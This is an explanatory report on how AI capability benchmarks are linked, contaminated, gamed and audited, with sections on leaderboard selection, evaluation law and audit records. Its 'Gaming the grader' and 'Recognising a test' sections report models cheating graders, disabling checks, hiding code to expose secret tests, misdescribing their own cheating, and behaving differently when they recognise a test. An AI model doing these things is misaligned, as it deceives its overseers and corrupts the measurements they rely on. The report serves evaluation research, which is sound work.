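Suppose a model solves 90% of an old suite and 30% of its harder successor. A more capable model has attempted only the new suite and scored 60%. To continue the old trend line, the owner needs to know what the second model would have scored on the old tasks.

The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| | New suite | Old suite |
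|---|---|---|
| Model that attempted both | 30%, odds of 0.43 | 90%, odds of 9 |
| Later model | 60%, odds of 1.5 | Estimated odds of 31.5, or about 97% |

The model that attempted both suites has odds of success 21 times as high on the old tasks as on the new ones. If the same ratio holds for the later model, its odds on the old tasks are 1.5 × 21 = 31.5, a success rate of about 97%.

The difference between the two models is much easier to see on the new suite than on the old one. The later model's odds of success are 3.5 times the earlier model's on both suites, but this raises the score from 90% to 97% on the old suite and from 30% to 60% on the new one. The owner should therefore plot the trend on a scale of ability, such as the logarithm of the odds, instead of converting every score back into old-suite percentages.

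The owner can also link the two suites with **shared tasks**, which are old tasks kept unchanged in the new suite. If an old model solved 20 of 40 shared tasks and a new model solves 32, their odds of solving a shared task are 1 and 4, and the owner can place both models on one scale. This works even if the developer has withdrawn the old model, because the owner needs only its stored results. It stops working when the new model solves all 40, so the owner should choose shared tasks that strong models still fail.

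Both methods assume that the old and new tasks draw on the same ability. The simple calculation above also assumes that tasks within a suite are about equally difficult and that a gain in ability raises the odds of success by the same factor on every task. An owner with results for each task can avoid assuming equal difficulty by fitting the educational-testing formula to each task individually. The scaffold, budget and other conditions must also match, or the link will include the effect of any difference.

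A second model that has attempted both suites can test the link. If it solves 50% of the old tasks, a ratio of 21 predicts that it will solve 4.5% of the new ones. If it solves 15% instead, its ratio is 5.7, so no single number connects the two suites. This could happen if the new tasks need a skill that the second model has and the first lacks. The owner can still publish both series, but should not join them.

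If **contamination** has exposed the linking model to the old tasks in training, its 90% is too high, and the new tasks look harder by comparison than they are. Every later score on the new suite then converts to an ability estimate that is too high. Shared tasks have the same weakness because they are the oldest in the suite, and newer models have had more chances to see them.

The link also has a margin of error. With 100 equally difficult tasks in each suite and one run per task, the ratio of 21 could plausibly be from about 10 to 46, and the later model's estimated score on the old suite from 94% to 99%. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, an error at the edge of that range would shift all the new points together by about seven and a half months, which would look like a sudden jump or stall in progress when the suite changed. Repeated runs and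 more linking models reduce the error.

Linking the two versions after the old suite has saturated is much riskier. A model that solves 99 of 100 old tasks has about twice the odds of success of one that solves 98, so a single task can move the link by nearly seven months on the same curve. The owner should run both versions while several models score well away from 0% and 100% on each.

Time-horizon suites also link new tasks to old ones through the time each task takes humans, which places new tasks on the old scale before any model attempts them. This works only as well as human time predicts difficulty for models, and on METR's suite difficulty hardly changed with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots of that relationship, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

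### What school tests do

Organisers of long-running school tests have faced this problem for decades. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, repeats a set of secret questions from one round to the next. The OECD publishes a link error, which readers have to include when they calculate the uncertainty of any change between rounds.

The United States has tracked pupils' reading and mathematics since the 1970s with a national test. In 1986, reading scores fell implausibly, and investigators traced much of the drop to changes in the order and timing of the questions. When the organisers revised the test in 2004, they gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils in the same year, so that they could separate the effect of the revision from real changes in pupils' performance.

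AI evaluators can make a stronger link between two versions of a test than schools can. A pupil who takes both versions may be tired or remember questions from the first, so schools compare groups. A model with frozen parameters can attempt both versions repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. But the ability of 15-year-olds changes slowly, and schools can plan a revision over years. Evaluators have only the few months before the old suite saturates to find models that are informative on both suites. They could immediately adopt the practice of publishing a link error. A chart that joins two versions of a suite without a link error makes readers too confident in the change.

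### An index that links many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends linking from two suites to many. It treats each benchmark much as the educational-testing formula treats a task, and fits

expected score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. Models do not all need to have attempted the same benchmarks. If a 2023 model attempted only an old benchmark, a 2026 model only a new one, and a model from 2025 both, the 2025 model connects the other two. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones continue the scale, provided that enough models have attempted both.

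The drawback is that one number has to represent every kind of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores a record 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but on the software version it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Adding mathematics benchmarks to the overall index would therefore favour Astra, and adding software benchmarks would favour Fable.

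The same dependence affects estimates of whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

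METR relied on an index of this type in its November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research.

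This estimate depends on the links between benchmarks as well as on the models. A claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down. If newer benchmarks replaced older ones over the same period, an error in linking them could look like an acceleration.

The trend line also depends on which models are on the chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart three ways, with only the public models, only the Opus models, or only the largest model family at each date. dprkay suspects that two of the unnamed models on the chart are other versions of public models released on the same dates, which would count the same advance twice. dprkay also thinks the data fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That rate is within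 METR's interval, but the explanation matters for forecasting, because a jump from a larger model need not recur, while growth driven by AI research could continue to accelerate.

An index built from benchmarks also covers only what those benchmarks test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

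Converting the index into time horizons requires another link, between Epoch's scale and METR's. Naam's estimate of an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for leading models in September came from such a conversion. The later report that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of a working week suggests that Naam's figure was too high. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours with a slope of 0.6, and 10 hours with a slope of 1.

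## Protecting the suite from training to the test

Harder tasks and careful linking keep a trend meaningful only if rising scores still reflect rising ability. Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the answers or on very similar tasks, exploited the grader, or recognised a test and behaved differently. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Keeping tasks secret helps with some of these problems but does almost nothing about others.

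### Leaked answers

The best-documented leak involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source software. Each task comes from a real bug whose report and fix were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too.

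OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, which is not named in the description. A model working only from the description should nearly always fail such a task, so a success suggests that the model may have seen the task in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it named a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and the software version that introduced that parameter.

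On a suite of 500 tasks, 31 successes add 6.2 percentage points to a score. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so leaked details could raise a score by about as much as half a year of reported progress.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and changed its approach according to the answers, which makes this an adaptive search for faults in a fixed suite. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. These probes show that the models had seen the tasks, but they do not measure how much this raised each model's score.

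A controlled experiment gives some idea of how much training on the test can raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The first model scored far below 100% even though its training data included every answer, so a middling score is no evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test.

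A leak that adds the same amount to every later model's score causes a single jump in the trend line. If exposure instead grows as people discuss the tasks online, the line is too steep while exposure keeps growing.

### Practice on similar tasks

Developers often filter test tasks out of their training data, but many filters only look for shared wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items and looked for overlap in both wording and meaning.

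Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured what such filters miss. They searched 260 GB of Olmo 3's published training data for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test task but teach a model how to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The search probably missed some duplicates, because it covered only 1% of the data from the first stage of training.

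The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10–11 points. Training on problems that resembled MuSR without duplicating it made little difference.

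This kind of practice would be harmless if the skill carried over to other work, but in these experiments it mostly didn't carry over even to related benchmarks. The evidence is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the comparison test.

Practice for the test can raise scores equally on a suite's public and held-out tasks, so comparing the two, which is the usual check for a leak, may not reveal it. A better check is a separate suite that tests the same ability, on which the model scores well above chance and well below 100%.

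Training on similar tasks can have a large effect on a trend line when only a few tasks determine its latest points. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the leading models' horizons lay in 2025. The topics of those tasks are public. A developer that trained heavily on the same topics, even unintentionally, could lengthen its model's horizon considerably.

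### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

To test how much its results depend on public tasks, METR recalculated every model's horizon from the private tasks alone. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 34 are public, with their solutions and a request not to train on them. These 34 include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems.

Without the public tasks, most 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down. The 80% horizons generally moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell unusually far, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that drop equals about three months on the trend line.

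To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model had not fully mastered. Almost the whole difference came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them and succeeded in 25–50% of its attempts at the other three. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of the four tasks and in 86% of its attempts at the other.

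METR's explanation is that a few tasks can change a model's time horizon a lot, and that RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, including in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. All the RE-Bench tasks are public, so excluding public tasks also excludes a type of work at which Opus 4.6 may really excel. New private tasks of the same type would distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic's statement also doesn't rule out training on similar tasks. For the other models, the small changes are good evidence against leaked answers but weaker evidence against training on similar tasks, which could have raised their scores on the private tasks too.

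### Publishing the best of many attempts

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Users keep writing new questions, so there is no answer key to leak. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) still found several ways the ratings could mislead. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

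Their main finding is that the site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Every rating has some random error, so the highest of many is likely to be too high. If N equally good versions have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the best rating exceeds the true one by an average of

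0.56s for N = 2, 1.54s for N = 10 and about 2.0s for N = 27.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the standard error, s, is about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by luck. Picking the best version gains more when the versions differ. Two variants of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The typical gain is unclear from the paper's simulations, because one passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives about 50 points for 20.

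The same selection can happen on a fixed suite. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, reporting the best of ten runs adds about 2.3 points to the score. If developers make the same number of hidden attempts each year, every score on a trend line rises by about the same amount and the slope doesn't change. If they make more attempts each year, the slope becomes too steep.

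An outsider who sees only the published score cannot tell how many attempts preceded it. Singh and colleagues found the private versions by collecting random matches from the site over three months. They want the site to publish every submission permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three per developer at a time. An independent evaluator can remove most of the luck by running the released model again, because the new runs have new errors.

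Fresh questions did not prevent training to the test on the Arena either. When researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

### Gaming the grader

Reward hacking can also raise a score, and CAISI found examples when it searched its old transcripts. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a specified software flaw, but the grader checks only for the resulting damage. GPT-4o flooded one server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with tricks such as disabling the check that was failing.

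Those five passes added only one point to o4-mini's score. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, METR caught the model hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it scored such attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it scored them as successes. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several important long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

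Attempts to cheat are common across developers' models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and knows of no successful cheating that remains in the published results.

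Evaluators need records of what a model did, because asking it about cheating is not a reliable check. The models in AISI's study described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. CAISI found that language models reviewed transcripts more reliably when they had the intended solution for comparison.

Another way to measure cheating is to set tasks that models can pass only by cheating. CAISI's *Background* describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no such pattern and attributes the differences in cheating between models mainly to how developers train them. If AISI is right, a new training method could make a trend line jump up or down without any change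 in ability.

### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

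The researchers measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it unprompted or acting on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence that recognition can change behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, models acted covertly more often when experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning.

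The effect on a propensity trend could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises half of them, the measured rate is 6%. If its successor recognises 90% and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, although both models would misbehave equally often in real use.

A model that recognises a capability test may deliberately underperform or look for the answer key, so its score can be too low or too high. Li and colleagues released software that can measure how easily models recognise a particular suite, and an owner could use it before freezing the tasks. Keeping tasks secret offers little protection against recognition, since a private task can look just as artificial as a public one.

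### Held-out sets and blind testing

Held-out tasks work best against leaked answers, including ones that models look up during a run. CAISI reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

A held-out set still becomes less secret with use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every task an evaluator sends. On Chatbot Arena, developers can collect every question users ask their models this way. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one private version to 19.4% with three. Evaluators can avoid sending tasks to the developer by running open-weight models themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for closed models they depend on the developer's promise not to keep the data.

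Test information can also leak through scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of a held-out set among the ways in which test information reaches a model. A developer that tries fifty versions of a model on a secret set and releases the best has selected for performance on those tasks without reading any of them. The suite's owner therefore needs to limit the number of submissions as well as access to the tasks.

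The US government began a programme of blind testing in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) as a neutral third party that tests models on data it does not release. Organisations can submit a dataset with a task, or a model for testing. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both as controlled unclassified information, a US legal category with its own handling rules.

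NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all based on images: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genetic variants, and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies. The test plans are public, and NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. A developer therefore can't hide its weaker submissions, although it could still choose between versions privately before submitting one.

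AITE is too new to show how well this works. It launched with results from only one model, and Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* notes that participation is voluntary. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not carry over to other tasks. AITE's first tests are short questions about images, which give a model fewer opportunities to game the grader than long agent tasks do, so they will not show whether blind testing works for agents.

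### Why secret suites saturate too

Akhtar and colleagues found that the private benchmarks they studied were about as saturated as the public ones, so they conclude that owners should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a suite useful for long. This is good advice, but secrecy may still protect against contamination.

If models improve quickly, they will quickly saturate even a perfectly secret suite. Secrecy is supposed to make high scores believable, but the saturation index cannot measure whether it does, because the index is the same whether a model scores 97% through skill or by memorizing the test.

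The sample also had too few private benchmarks, only four, to rule out an effect. Since 29 of all 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, the chance that none of the four would be highly saturated was about 7% even if secrecy made no difference. Even finding none would therefore not have met the usual 5% threshold for significance.

### Rewritten tasks and retirement dates

An owner can look for memorised answers by writing a parallel version of each task that needs the same skill but has different details. The new versions may be harder by accident, so the owner should first try them on a model that predates the suite's publication. Suppose this model solves 50% of the originals and 46% of the rewrites. If the odds shift equally for a new model that solves 80% of the originals, it should solve about 77% of the rewrites. If it solves only 68%, leaked answers may explain the nine-point shortfall.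 With 200 tasks in each set, chance could also explain it, so the owner should use several older models and repeated runs.

Lightly rewriting a test task leaves a semantic duplicate, which a model that learned the original may also solve. Heavier rewriting avoids this but may change what the task tests. Neither reliably reveals whether a model has practiced on similar tasks, since on MuSR such practice helped as much with unseen problems as with seen ones.

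Retiring a test suite limits how long leaked tasks can distort scores. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 70%. Some of them instead have tests that are too lenient, but human reviewers found this to be the most common problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Models that score 80% are therefore probably passing some of the other broken tasks by guessing what the tests check for, or by remembering or looking up the fix.

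Evaluators don't all retire a suite at the same time. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 still included SWE-bench Verified, three months after OpenAI dropped it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 tasks. If a suite's owner announced a retirement date at release, everyone would have the same deadline, and the owner couldn't drop the suite just because a result was unwelcome. The owner should also commit to retiring it early if scores approach the ceiling or probes find a serious leak.

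### Keeping tasks secret from developers but open to auditors

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the tasks, tests and reference solutions. If 30% of the tasks in a private suite were broken, readers could not find out. The rules can be secret too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because it hides part of its evaluation process, and most people did not know about the private testing there until outsiders investigated.

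Publishing only a sample of the tasks helps protect a suite. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. Both the public and secret parts should include tasks of every type. If METR had kept two or three RE-Bench tasks private, it could have checked whether Opus 4.6 did as well on those as on the public ones.

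The owner can give a few auditors full access to the secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement. They would read the tasks, graders and a random sample of transcripts, then publish how many tasks they found broken. They should not work for any developer whose models the suite tests. An outside host such as NIST could provide the secure setting, but AITE's public test plans only let readers judge a test's design, so someone independent still has to check the individual tasks.

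The owner can also publish a cryptographic hash when freezing the suite. This is a short code computed from the task files that would change if the files were altered. After retiring the suite, the owner releases the tasks so that anyone can check them against the hash and examine them for faults. Tasks needed to link the suite to its next version should stay secret for longer, with access only for auditors.

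## Keeping a record that an auditor can rerun

An auditor who can read a suite's secret tasks must still check that the published score came from those tasks and that the evaluator calculated it correctly. They can rescore the saved transcripts, rerun the same suite on the same model, or repeat the study with new tasks. People may call a result "reproducible" after any of these checks, but each one finds different faults and needs different records.

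### Rescoring saved transcripts

To rescore a result, the auditor grades the original transcripts again and recalculates the published figures. This uses few resources because it needs no new runs of the model, and it works even after the developer has withdrawn the model. It can reveal grading mistakes, cheating that the grader missed, errors in the analysis and doubtful exclusions.

Excluding a few runs can noticeably change a score. Suppose a model succeeds in 660 of 1,200 runs, or 55%. If the evaluator drops 60 failed runs as infrastructure faults, the score rises to 57.9%. Some of the 60 may really have been faults, but the auditor can judge this only if the evaluator kept the transcripts of those runs.

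The auditor can regrade a random sample of transcripts instead of all of them. If a sample of 100 contains no grading errors, the true error rate is below about 3% (at 95% confidence). Errors at that rate could still account for half of a 6-point gap between two models if they all favoured one of them. A clean sample of 300 lowers the limit to 1%.

Checking records can weaken an argument without overturning its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found that the summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR judged the report's own evidence inadequate but agreed, based on evidence from elsewhere, that the risk was very low.

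If the grader is a language model, its provider may withdraw it before the audit. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls this a significant problem in the Alliance's own test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race, and recommends a written procedure for replacing the grader. The Alliance's staff also read the raw data and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

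Rescoring takes the transcripts as given. If a developer ran a suite ten times and saved only the best run, rescoring would confirm the best run's score. Rescoring also can't show whether the transcripts came from the model named in the report.

### Rerunning the suite on the same model

A rerun can expose invented or selectively reported results, and settings the evaluator forgot to record. The auditor needs the same model snapshot, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed.

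Before the rerun, the auditor should work out how large a difference chance could produce. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. At that level, if the developer published one run and the auditor averages six, the two results will differ by up to 3.2 points in 95% of cases, even if the developer reported honestly. Publishing the best of ten runs raises a score by about 2.3 points, which is within that range, so a rerun of one suite will often fail to detect it.

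Rerunning several suites makes this kind of selection easier to detect. With five equally noisy suites, chance would move the average difference by no more than about 1.4 points 95% of the time, so an average drop of 2.3 points would be suspicious.

A rerun repeats any fault in the suite itself. Impossible tasks will still be impossible, and a model that memorised the answers can still reproduce them. If the auditor uses the original scaffold code, its bugs will also recur. Rewriting the scaffold from the published description can expose such bugs, but then a difference in scores could come from either version.

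### Repeating the study with new tasks

An auditor who writes new tasks of the same kind can test whether the finding holds beyond the original suite. This is the best of the three checks for detecting leaked answers, a scaffold fitted too closely to the test tasks, or an unrepresentative choice of tasks. The auditor needs to know how the owner wrote, selected and rejected tasks, and how much elicitation each model received, but doesn't need the original transcripts.

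It is also the least precise check. In the earlier example of two models on 200 tasks, model A led model B by 6 points, with a paired standard error of 2.4 points. A study with 200 new tasks would have a similar error, so chance alone could make the two gaps differ by up to 6.7 points. A second study that found no gap would therefore not contradict the first.

A large difference may only mean that the new tasks are harder. The auditor can check this by running an old model on both sets, as with rewritten tasks.

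Someone with a small budget should start with rescoring, since paying for new runs makes little sense if the grader is wrong. If the score itself is in doubt, the next step is a rerun. New tasks are worth the expense when a decision depends on what the model can do outside the suite.

### What the record should contain

Developers have no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities. The records below would support all three checks.

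| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Suite version, with a hash of every task and grader file | Confirm that the tasks and graders match the frozen version |
| Exact model snapshot, host and dates of the runs | Request the same model and look for changes by the host |
| Scaffold code and the software it depends on | Rebuild the agent |
| Prompts, tools, internet access, sampling settings, and token and time limits | Repeat the run conditions |
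| Full transcript of every run, including failed and restarted ones | Regrade the work and look for cheating |
| Grader's output for each run, with its version and instructions | Separate the grader's mistakes from the model's |
| Every exclusion or changed mark, with the reason and who decided | Recalculate the score under a different rule |
| Analysis code and the result of each run | Reproduce the published figures and their error margins |
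| Rules for writing, selecting and rejecting tasks | Write comparable new tasks |
| Log of elicitation attempts | Judge whether the models received comparable effort |

A hash doesn't show when somebody calculated it, so the evaluator should give the hashes to an outside party before testing begins. An outsider should also hold a count of the runs, perhaps from the company that hosts the model, because a developer can leave unfavourable runs out of its own log.

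Storage is not a serious obstacle, since 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens each would fill at most 200 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Confidentiality is a harder problem because transcripts can contain secret tasks, working attacks or personal data. The evaluator can give the full record to an auditor and publish the settings, the exclusions and the result for each task.

### What the law requires of tests

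The European Union and three American states regulate how developers assess their most capable models. None of these laws requires a fixed suite.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which goes beyond ordinary benchmarks.

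A frozen set of tasks would probably qualify as a "standardised protocol", but depending on how the term is interpreted, a written procedure for an adaptive search might too. The words "state of the art" also make it risky to rely on one version forever, since a suite can saturate within months.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Providers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes model evaluations as a range of methods to be used throughout a model's life.

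The code requires reproducibility, which favours fixed suites, but it also requires more than that. METR's example safety framework (2025), which draws mainly on the code, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. A developer that ran only an old suite with a small token budget would probably fail this requirement, however well it documented the runs.

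Signatories must also have qualified outsiders assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should receive, including the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. A signatory is exempt if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. This is the closest the code comes to needing a fixed suite, because a fair comparison would require giving both models the same tasks.

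The state laws focus on planning and disclosure. California's SB 53 is already in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has since adopted SB 315, which closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send risk assessments to state officials (DLA Piper, 2026). These provisions let developers choose their own tests and don't specifically require open-ended testing.

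Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Cooley, 2026). The audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could probably complete it without rerunning any tests, although a developer that promised in its framework to use a particular suite would have to show that it had done so.

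The Illinois audit could still improve records. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. It also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, so an auditor may see evidence that the public can't request.

### Fixing the conditions before the result

A regulator that has to approve or restrict a model needs the test conditions to be set in advance as well as documented. Otherwise, a developer could choose a test because the model did well on it and still document every step. Setting the conditions in advance also prevents the regulator from adjusting the test to get the answer it wants.

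This is a practical problem because there are many reasonable choices. Suppose a model exceeds a legal limit, and any one reasonable analysis has a 20% chance of missing this. A developer who tries five independent analyses and reports the most favourable has a 67% chance of appearing to comply. Real analyses share data, so the chance would be lower, but still above 20%.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the benchmark estimate behind the roughly twofold speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices. If a law had limited the speed-up to two times, someone who chose the analysis afterwards could have put Anthropic on either side of the limit.

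Committing to a test procedure in advance also protects developers. A regulator can't switch to a harder test after seeing a result it dislikes, and rival companies face the same conditions. If a developer challenges a decision in court, the judge can check whether the regulator followed the published procedure and doesn't have to decide which test is best.

This argument also applies to adaptive search, because a regulator could set the search's budget, permitted methods, grader and stopping rule before it begins. But a fixed suite leaves fewer decisions to make during the test, so an auditor can more easily check that the tester kept to the plan.

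### The danger of a checklist

A named battery of tests can become a checklist. Developers train for it, regulators treat a pass as proof of safety, and nobody is responsible for harms it leaves out. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations raised this concern about NIST's draft benchmark guidance, warning that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation and that a well-run evaluation can still miss the most important harms.

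The most consequential decision in the Alliance's housing test was what to measure. A suite that never varies a buyer's race can't reveal racial steering, however many times an auditor reruns it. Even a perfect audit record doesn't solve this problem, because it documents only the tests that people chose to run.

Supporters of a fixed battery can reply that it should be a minimum requirement. Developers would have to explain any failure on it and, even after passing, keep looking for others. The EU's rules already combine standardised protocols with adversarial testing. The Alliance also wants both. It asks NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination and to recommend human review, red-teaming and field testing for high-stakes uses. Held-out tasks can make it harder to train for the battery, and regular new versions can add tests for harms discovered later.

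Leaving the tests unnamed still results in a checklist, because "The developer has documented its methods" is an item somebody can tick off. That item is also easier to satisfy than a test the developer didn't choose.

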